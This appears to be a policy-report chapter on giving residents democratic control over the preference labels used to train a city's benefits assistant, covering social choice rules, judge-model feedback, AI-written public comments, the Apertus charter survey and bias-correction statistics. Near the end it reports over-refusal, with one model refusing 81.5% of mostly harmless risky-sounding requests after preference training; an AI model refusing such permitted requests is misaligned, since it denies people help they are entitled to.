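The city can also have each principle scored separately. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests treating principles as voters, so that a model learns to rate answers on each principle alone and then combines the ratings. Suppose the encouraging draft scores 8 for rights and 4 for avoiding risk, while the cautious one scores 6 and 9. The encouraging draft then wins only if rights receive more than 5/7 of the total weight, or about 71%. An elected council could set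 that weight in public and defend it, though the individual scores would still come from the judge.

The comparison with officials is weakest when it comes to correcting mistakes. A claimant can challenge a caseworker's reading of the statute, a tribunal can overturn it, and other caseworkers then have to follow the ruling. Nobody can appeal a preference label this way, because training usually ends before the resident sees an answer. The city would have to create a substitute process in which an official rules on disputed readings, adds each ruling to the rubric, and has the affected pairs scored again. Without this process, residents have no control over how the text they approved is interpreted.

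### Whose feedback counts, and how much power it has

Conitzer and colleagues start instead from the problem that developers combine people's feedback without deciding how. They argue that social choice theory, the study of how to turn many preferences into one decision, should guide who gives feedback and how developers count it. The people an AI system affects might choose representatives or delegate their say, or developers might draw a representative sample.

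The counting rule matters even if the city knows everyone's preferences perfectly. In one example, 23 people rank three options, and three well-known voting rules produce three different winners. Some standard methods of training on human preferences implicitly use the Borda count, which awards points by rank and can give a different result when near-copies of an option are added.

For example, suppose 60 residents prefer the encouraging draft and 40 the cautious one, so the encouraging draft wins. Then the model writes a second cautious draft that everyone finds slightly worse than the original, and residents rank all three, with two points for first place and one for second. The encouraging draft gets 60 × 2 = 120 points. The original cautious draft gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 and wins, although nobody has changed their mind. A perfect forecast of residents' rankings would give the same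 result, so someone still has to choose the scoring rule, however accurate the model is.

Ovadya and colleagues instead ask how much power an authority has given up. Their framework has six levels, shown here for a city deciding on a rubric for advice about appeals.

| Level | What residents do | What the city keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing formal | The whole decision |
| 1 | Make recommendations | Freedom to interpret or ignore them |
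| 2 | Write a rubric the city can use directly | A veto under rules fixed in advance |
| 3 | Write a binding rubric | Control over when to ask residents |
| 4 | Do so whenever an agreed event occurs, such as a change of judge model | Control over how the process works |
| 5 | Also decide when and how to hold such processes, within checks and balances | No unilateral power over this subject |

Collective Constitutional AI is rated at about level 1 in this framework. A simulated panel would leave the city at level 0 however accurate it was, because democratic processes require some equality among participants, and a simulation has no participants. A higher level isn't always better, since a binding process that leaves people uninformed or excludes some of them can commit the city to a bad rule. The case for sharing power is strongest when a decision has large effects on people who can't easily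 opt out. Claimants can ignore the assistant while the city still answers the phone, but ignoring it becomes much harder once the city closes the phone line.

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries about giving the majority this kind of power over AI. The essay contrasts pluralist democracy, in which people with very different values share control of government, with a homogenising kind that imposes the majority's values on everyone. If a town that is 80% Catholic votes on whether Muslims may build a mosque, the mosque may never be built. Masley also argues that chatbots would give worse answers if they copied public opinion, noting that more Americans view Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, favourably than unfavourably. Masley would prefer different communities to have their own models.

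Much of that argument concerns private products, which people can refuse to use. A city's assistant speaks for the government, so residents have a much better claim to control it. The worry is still a reason to limit what they decide by majority. A 58% preference for encouragement would be a poor reason to encourage every claimant, including those who can't afford to lose money. A majority could more reasonably require the assistant to state the deadline and the risk, and leave the choice to the claimant, who bears that risk.

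### Computer-generated comments as a precedent

Anyone can respond during notice and comment, so American agencies already have to decide what to do with submissions that no member of the public wrote. The FCC received more than 20 million comments on its net neutrality rules in 2017, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. New York's attorney general later exposed an effort funded by the broadband industry to flood the FCC with paid-for comments, according to a statement published by the advocacy group Free Press. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* that the tax authorities now face an overwhelming number of comments, often written by AI.

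The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued recommendations on the problem in 2021. Danielle Schulkin, one of its attorneys, describes them in *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (The Regulatory Review, 2021). They cover tools for blocking bots and grouping duplicates, openness about how agencies handle such comments, and guidance to the public on which kinds of comment would help most.

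Everyone involved agreed that it is wrong to submit comments under stolen names, but they disagreed about mass campaigns. Some wanted to discourage them because rulemaking "is not supposed to be a plebiscite". Others thought agencies could learn from them about public values, or about how many people will comply with a rule. Some saw a use even for computer-generated comments, since a bot can find broken links and wrong legal citations in a draft. The Conference left these disagreements open and advised agencies on managing the comments they receive.

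Marcum and Paine (2026), who both handled public comments as federal officials, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Published comment counts can also be badly wrong. Until September 2026, anyone attaching a file on Regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to its public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this and watched one count rise from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a grants rule that had received about 164,000.

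Synthetic feedback fits this precedent quite well. If a judge model's critique includes the point that a draft omits a way to extend the deadline, an official should check that point regardless of its source. If the judge labels the encouraging draft as better in 20,000 pairs, the city has one judge's preference repeated 20,000 times, much like copies of a form letter. Reporting those labels as "what residents prefer" would be like submitting comments under the names of residents who never made them.

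A comment written with AI can still be democratic input. If a claimant with little English asks a chatbot to write down her objection to the rubric, her comment counts because she is entitled to a say and stands behind it. Similarly, five thousand claimants who sign the same letter are still five thousand people, and the groups in the Free Press statement make a related point when they insist that agencies must not treat genuine mass comments like fraudulent ones.

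### AI summaries of consultations

Officials can also use a model to read what people send them. Lazar and Manuali see promise in this, because a government that can process more responses can consult more people. But they report that models tend to capture what many people said, miss what only a few said, and do worse on long inputs. In one test on comments to a US agency about AI policy, models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways.

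These weaknesses are a particular problem for administrative input, where one well-founded comment can matter more than thousands that repeat the same point. In a consultation on the appeals rubric, for example, most of the 3,000 respondents might ask for a friendlier tone, while twelve explain that the tribunal cut their award after the assistant encouraged them to appeal. The summary "respondents broadly favour encouragement" would describe most of the responses accurately but omit the twelve that the official most needs to read.

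People who summarise consultations also make mistakes, but Lazar and Manuali want models held to a higher standard because one model's bias can affect every consultation and only a person can be held accountable for an error. A city could link each statement in the summary to the original responses and have staff read a random sample. Staff should also read every response that fits none of the model's categories, since the twelve are most likely to be among them.

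Agencies that skip these steps may face trouble in court. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions associated with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

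### Conditions for administrative input

There is a strong case for letting officials use synthetic feedback. It costs about a hundredth as much as human labels, so a small office can afford to cover unusual situations, such as appeals by people who care for a disabled relative. A fixed judge model applies one rubric to every pair without tiring, and officials can rerun it later, which they can't do with a rater who has left. Its mistakes are also consistent, but that makes them easier to find and correct.

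To count as administrative input, the labels should meet four conditions:

- **Officials have validated the judge on this task.** The panel test covers the same kinds of pairs, and officials repeat it for each new judge version or rubric.
- **The city discloses what the labels are.** Besides naming the judge and publishing the rubric, it describes the labels as a model's scores, never as residents' views.
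- **People can challenge the judge's reading.** The city publishes some contested pairs with the judge's choices. Anyone can dispute a choice, and someone with the power to change the rubric replies in writing.
- **A named official adopts the labels.** She records what she relied on and what she changed, and answers for the result.

An official has to read some of the labels she adopts, or adoption becomes the kind of approval that the humanities-grants officials gave to ChatGPT's answers. The work is manageable. If a city adapts a model with 20,000 labelled pairs and 5% of them are contested, the official has to review 1,000 pairs, which takes about 33 hours at two minutes each. A sample is enough for the routine pairs. If she reads 300 at random and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Someone other than the judge should decide which pairs are contested, since a judge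 with a strong leaning may treat a contested question as an easy one.

Her note might read:

> **Adoption of synthetic feedback (illustration only).** I approve these labels for training the benefits assistant. They are a model's scores, not a survey of residents. In our test, the model favoured encouraging answers more often than the panel did. I read all 1,000 contested pairs, reversed the labels on 140, and removed 60 that the rubric did not cover. I have asked the council to decide how the assistant should weigh the risk of a lower award. I will reply within 30 days to any objection sent to me.

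If the city buys a finished service, the official can apply the same conditions to the assistant's answers rather than to the labels, and test the assistant before adopting it.

### What the positions would still dispute

Lazar and Manuali could accept the note for an assistant that gives advice. They would resist a similar note for a model that ranks late appeals, because a claimant who loses still can't inspect the reasoning behind her rank. The official could answer that she decides each case herself, and the dispute would then depend on how often she departs from the ranking.

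Conitzer and colleagues would ask how the city chose its panel and combined the panel's answers, since the official judges the model against the panel. Even careful validation would mislead her if the panel had the wrong people on it, or if adding near-copies of an option could change the result. Ovadya and colleagues would point out that the official holds all the power. The four conditions make her easier to hold to account, but residents get at most level 1, which may be too little if the city's advice has large effects on people with nowhere else to turn.

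Masley would object to the panel itself. If the official reverses labels whenever most of the panel disagrees with the judge, she may replace a company's single standard with the majority's. Reporting each group separately is useful only if she is willing to let the assistant help different people in different ways.

Advocates of synthetic feedback would object to the cost, since the 20,000 pairs would cost at most $400 and 33 hours of an official's time could easily cost several times that. They could add, correctly, that hired human raters have rarely met these conditions either, because companies seldom publish the raters' instructions and no official adopts their labels. That seems to be a reason to require more of human labels when a public body relies on them. But the advocates are right that a spot check is enough for labels about grammar or format.

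## Bringing people's judgement into the labels

An official who reads a thousand contested pairs brings one person's judgement into the labels. Residents can contribute theirs at five points, from writing the charter to complaining about the finished assistant.

| Where people take part | What they settle | What the judge model still settles |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the charter | Which principles the judge applies | What the principles mean in each case |
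| Approving the charter | Whether any principle is unacceptable | What the principles mean in each case |
| Labelling answers | Which answer wins in the pairs they see | Every other pair |
| Checking a sample of the judge's labels | How far the judge departs from people, and in which direction | Every label, unless the office corrects for the difference |
| Complaining after release | Which failures the office hears about | Every label, until the next round of training |

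A charter is cheap and affects every label, but its effect depends on how the judge interprets it. Human labels avoid that problem, but they cost far more and cover only the pairs people see. Poland's PLLuM used preference labels from people, while Apertus relied on a charter. According to slides from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026), Apertus learned its behaviour "without direct human feedback". The Swiss public had input through a survey about the charter.

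### What the Swiss charter survey tested

In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote eleven articles for the first version of Apertus, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. They recruited 163 Swiss residents through the online survey platform Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich, and asked how far AI chatbots should follow each article. About 88% of respondents passed an attention check.

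Average agreement was 97.3% excluding neutral answers, and 90.8% of all answers were favourable when neutral ones were counted. The exact sample size is a little unclear, because the published results include shares of 0.5%, while one person out of 163 would be 0.6%.

No article in the survey came close to being found objectionable by a fifth of these respondents, a share that would have stood out in the results. But neither recruitment route draws residents at random, and respondents judged the principles one at a time.

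In the appeal example, the principles conflict. Article 4, on preventing harm, and Article 6, on educating people without giving licensed advice, seem to support the cautious draft. Article 8, on autonomy, arguably supports telling the claimant she can file today and leaving the risk to her. Agreement was 98.9% for Article 4, 92.6% for Article 6 and 96.4% for Article 8. Because nearly everyone endorsed all three, a judge can't use their endorsement to decide which article should take priority.

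A second task came closer by asking respondents to rank the articles by importance. Preventing harm ranked high, and Article 5, on resolving value conflicts, ranked among the lowest. Perhaps a list of agreeable principles gave people little reason to think about conflicts. Even a firm ranking would not settle the appeal, because someone who generally puts safety above autonomy may still accept a small risk for a good chance of recovering her money.

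Alibaba's Qwen3-32B settled such conflicts during training. It was given the whole charter, a question and an answer, and instructed to reply with a number from 1 to 9 without thinking or explaining. The developers tested the scores by having a model make a good answer progressively worse and checking whether Qwen's scores put the versions in the right order. This tests whether Qwen can detect a bad answer, but not whether its scores match residents' preferences between two good answers that favour different articles.

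Qwen3-32B, the model that made the answers worse, had also sorted the prompts into controversial and uncontroversial ones and written some of the candidate answers. For the 380,537 uncontroversial prompts, the developers used a reward model trained on 26 million pairs that people had helped to curate. Human preferences therefore had some indirect influence on these prompts, but the public's only traceable influence on the 72,698 controversial ones was its approval of the charter.

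The developers could have run a better test by asking each of the roughly 143 people who passed the attention check to compare ten pairs of answers on which two articles conflict. They could then have compared those choices with Qwen's. At two minutes a pair, this would have taken only about 48 hours of participants' time in total.

*Are We Aligned?* (2025) gives some reason to expect a gap, because it found discrepancies between the values language models rank highly in the abstract and the choices they make when they have to prioritise requirements.

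### Letting the public write the principles

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) warned against small independent groups making moral judgements with broad social effects, and recommended staying close to existing legal systems. The Swiss charter's starting point in constitutional values is partly in line with that advice, but a small group still wrote it. The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, plans to open the charter to wider participation.

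Anthropic had already tried this in Collective Constitutional AI. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) reports that about 1,000 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. That is roughly 34 votes per statement, enough to find broad agreement but too few to measure a close split. The resulting constitution had 75 clauses. Huang and colleagues (2024) reported that the model trained on it showed less social bias than a comparison model and performed about as well in language and mathematics.

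In 2025, OpenAI's collective alignment project tested principles through examples. More than 1,000 people from various countries ranked alternative answers to value-laden prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the charter for its own models. The rankings mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI itself decided which disagreements mattered, and it revised some passages and left others alone. Unlike the Swiss survey, this design can reveal a principle that sounds right but leads to answers people dislike.

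Neither method gives people much time to change their minds. In *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the AI Center at EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus, describes its own slower process from November 2025. It began by surveying 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Forty citizens then met in person for four full days and produced 20 proposals on regulating and supporting AI. Assuming seven-hour days, the meetings took 1,120 hours of citizens' time, and the assembly also needed staff, experts and rooms.

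An assembly like this is a poor way to label thousands of pairs, but it suits a question such as how much risk an assistant should mention to someone considering an appeal, because people may well change their view after hearing from claimants who lost money.

### Whose labels count

Even when people label answers directly, they may not represent the public. *Are We Aligned?* found that language models and AI practitioners both ranked fairness as the most important value, while a sample matching the US census did not. A judge that agrees with staff may therefore still disagree with the public.

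PRISM, a dataset from 2024, makes it possible to study this because it records who each rater is. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, talked to language models and scored the answers. Sana and colleagues took the 1,394 who had supplied usable comparisons and applied sortition, the selection by lot that organisers use for citizens' assemblies. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization, works as follows:

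1. Set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status so that a panel resembles American adults.
2. Find the possible panels that meet the quotas, and choose a lottery over them. The lottery gives the person least likely to be picked the best possible chance, then does the same for the next least likely, and so on.
3. Either draw one panel and train only on its members' labels, or keep everyone's labels and weight each person by their chance of selection.

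The weighted version minimises

L(θ) = (1/k) · Σ πᵢ Lᵢ(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, k is the panel size, πᵢ is person i's chance of selection, and Lᵢ is the average training loss on that person's labels. The loss is high when the model ranks answers differently from the labels. Someone with a 50% chance of selection counts five times as much as someone with a 10% chance, however many answers each scored.

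The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 people, who supplied 5,737 of the 57,750 pairs in the full set. The researchers trained Llama models of up to eight billion parameters and tested them on 3,000 questions based on the 75-clause public constitution. For the largest model, the version trained on everybody's pairs lost to the panel version in 61.8% of comparisons and to the weighted version in 52.0%.

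The gap between those two results is puzzling because, averaged over many draws, training on one panel has exactly the same objective as the weighted version. If representativeness explained the whole gain, the two should perform about equally well. The main result used only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. Training repeatedly on a tenth of the data may also have helped, although the ranking held when the researchers shortened the training to test this.

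Two other details limit what a city can take from the experiment. The panel matched America's ages and religions, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the test questions and ranked the answers, so a commercial model's rankings determined which model was closest to the public's constitution. The weighting itself is cheap and easy to copy, provided the office records who its raters are and protects those records.

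Raters also need to choose between answers that reflect different values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared answers from 21 language models with people's preferences on two broad dimensions of values, and found that the models' scores matched only 41% of the human ones. It criticises existing preference datasets because their answers usually come from sampling a model repeatedly, which produces variations on one outlook. Apertus 1.5 learned from answers sampled this way. Even a perfectly representative panel that sees twelve cautious answers about an appeal can only pick the best-written cautious one, so someone has to write the encouraging answer deliberately.

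### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Even a good panel can label only a fraction of a training set. Adding its labels to the judge's does little, because the judge's far more numerous labels outweigh them. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to estimate the judge's error and subtract it from the whole set:

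1. The judge labels every pair.
2. People label a random sample of the pairs.
3. The developers calculate the training loss for all pairs using the judge's labels.
4. For the sample, they calculate the loss twice, once with the judge's labels and once with people's. The difference estimates how much the judge distorts the loss.
5. They subtract that difference from the loss for all pairs and train the model on the result.

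In short:

corrected loss = judge's loss on all pairs − (judge's loss on the sample − people's loss on the sample)

The same arithmetic works for simple percentages. Suppose the judge picks the encouraging draft in 64% of 20,000 pairs. In a random sample of 400 of those pairs, the judge picks that draft in 62% and residents pick it in 51%. The judge's figure is 11 points too high in the sample, so subtracting 11 points from 64% gives a corrected figure of 53% for the whole set.

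The correction depends on several assumptions. The sample has to cover every kind of answer in the full set. If the sampled answers came from a different model than the rest, the developers must reweight them by how likely each model was to write them, and errors in those weights carry over into the result. The method also assumes that human comparisons are independent, which they aren't if a panel discusses the pairs together. Finally, it takes the raters' preferences as the truth, so if the raters are all university staff, the correction moves all 20,000 labels towards their views.

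The most important assumption for contested questions is that the judge usually agrees with people. Xia and colleagues prove a bound on the trained model's shortfall. One term in the bound grows with √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree and n is the number of human labels. Cutting disagreement from 40% to 10% therefore shrinks that term as much as collecting four times as many human labels.

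In the example above, the 400 human labels alone would give a margin of error of about five points. If the judge and residents disagree on 15% of pairs, the corrected estimate reduces that to just under four points. If they disagree on 40%, the margin rises to about six points, and the office would do better to ignore the judge. On a question that splits residents evenly, any judge will disagree with a randomly chosen resident half the time. The correction therefore saves the most human labour on routine questions and can make the estimate less precise on the most contested ones.

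The experiments support the method, with a similar limit. In the main tests, the researchers reversed 40% of the labels at random, then restored the true label for a fifth of all pairs. On one dialogue task, ordinary DPO trained on the mixed labels beat reference answers 55.3% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the corrected version and 68.0% for training on all the true labels. The correction recovered about 92% of the drop in win rate caused by the reversed labels.

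Random reversals are noise, though, while a commercial judge may err in one direction. In a more realistic test, a small Qwen model supplied the poor labels and a larger one stood in for people. The correction recovered about 60% of the loss. No people took part, so it is still unknown how well the method would correct a real judge towards real residents' views. The corrected labels would still be only evidence of those views, with no more democratic standing than any other forecast.

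### Where to spend the hours

The larger Apertus 1.5 model was trained on 245,898 preference pairs. If three people had judged each pair at two minutes a label, the work would have taken about 24,600 hours, or about 15 years for one full-time worker. At $25 an hour, it would have cost about $615,000. Few public projects would pay that much for labels on routine pairs, such as two explanations of a spreadsheet formula.

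The smaller Apertus model trained on 8,354 value-laden prompts in its charter stage. Having three people compare a pair of answers for each prompt would take about 835 hours, less time than the forty members of the citizens' assembly spent in their meetings, and would cost about $21,000. The prompts concern safety rather than benefits or schools, and the judge wrote feedback on single answers instead of comparing pairs, so these estimates indicate only the scale of the work.

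Human labels are best concentrated on contested questions, both because of their cost and because they make more difference there. The judge model and the human panel will usually agree about the date of a deadline, and official guidance can settle the matter when they don't. But no document can replace the judgement of the people who bear the risk when the question is whether to encourage an appeal, and the statistical correction is weakest on such questions.

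An office that follows this plan should keep each person's vote as a separate label. When residents split 60 to 40 on a pair, a majority vote of three people will pick the less popular answer about 35% of the time. With 15 people, that falls to about 21%, at five times the cost. Separate votes avoid this problem by preserving the 60 to 40 split across the training set. The office also has to give these labels their own final round of training or a higher weight, because 8,354 pairs mixed in with the rest would make up about 3% of the total.

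Finding the contested questions is the harder problem. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked their classifier against 800 labels from volunteers at the two Swiss universities, and it was right 73% of the time. The volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the items. An office that sends people only the prompts a model classifies as controversial will miss some contested ones, so it should also send a random sample of the rest.

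The controversial set for the first Apertus had 72,698 prompts, which would have taken about 7,300 hours to label in the same way. That is too much for most offices, but a random tenth of the prompts would have been manageable.

### When the labels are out of reach

A city that buys a finished service can't add labels, but residents can still help write the system prompt. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a shared repository in which every prompt has a version number, a record of who wrote it and a stated value, such as accessibility. The repository can run under one of three sets of rules. In an open repository, anyone with an account can propose prompts. In a curated one, maintainers check each prompt and make sure different groups are represented. In a veto-enabled one, chosen community organisations can also block a prompt until a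 review with a fixed deadline.

Mushkani tried this with a repository of 443 prompts from community partners in a North American city. One language model used the prompts to choose between options in 50 short cases about street space. It recommended a compromise in 24% of cases with a single author's prompt and in about half with prompts from the repository. Twelve raters from six groups, including disabled people and older people, scored how acceptable the answers were to their group. The average score was 4.35 out of 7 with the single author's prompt, 4.92 with curated prompts and 5.48 with the veto.

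With only two raters per group, those scores are little more than anecdotal, and a compromise is not always the right answer. The more useful finding is that changing who writes the prompt can visibly change the same model's advice. A prompt may not overcome a strong leaning the model learned in training, so the city should repeat its panel test with the new prompt.

Any kind of service can use complaints, and they can reveal problems that tests miss. Users of the first Apertus mostly reported that it broke down in long conversations, especially when they switched languages. No benchmark had measured this. Xu and colleagues added an automatic check for repetition to their tests. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the new release incorporates feedback on the first.

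Anyone can notice a chatbot repeating itself, but a resident who receives one cautious answer can't tell that the assistant is cautious with everyone. Xu and colleagues measured a shift towards caution using requests that sound risky but are mostly harmless. The smaller model refused 3.6% of them before the later stages of training and 81.5% afterwards, with most of the increase during preference training. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so these figures don't show how many refusals were mistakes. Residents could help decide that by labelling a few hundred of the refusals, whereas complaints alone would be unlikely to settle it.

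### How it can go wrong

Raters may hand the work back to a model. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that between 33% and 46% of crowdworkers on a summarising task had used one. Picking between two answers takes less effort than summarising, so fewer raters may turn to a model, but chatbots are also far more common now. If residents are evenly split on the appeal drafts, and a third of the raters paste the pair into a chatbot that always picks the encouraging one, the panel will seem to favour encouragement by two to one. The statistical correction will then treat a judge with the same lean as mostly right. Attention checks won't catch this, because a chatbot can pass them. Supervised sessions would catch it, and they are affordable for a few hundred contested pairs.

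A representative panel can also outvote the people most affected. If 2% of a city's adults have ever appealed a benefit decision, a panel of 145 that mirrors the city will include about three of them. Weighting by population doesn't help, because it gives them 2% of the influence. Drawing the panel from claimants avoids this problem for a benefits assistant, though smaller groups of claimants can still be outvoted. A veto like the one Mushkani describes protects a minority more firmly, but it gives power to whoever chooses the organisations that hold it.

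The last failure is a consultation that changes nothing. When almost everyone agrees with a charter, its developers have little reason to revise it, but they can still cite the result as public support. An office can guard against this by publishing beforehand what it will do with each possible result. For the appeal drafts, it might commit to replacing the judge's labels with residents' own if the two differ by more than ten points in any group large enough to measure.
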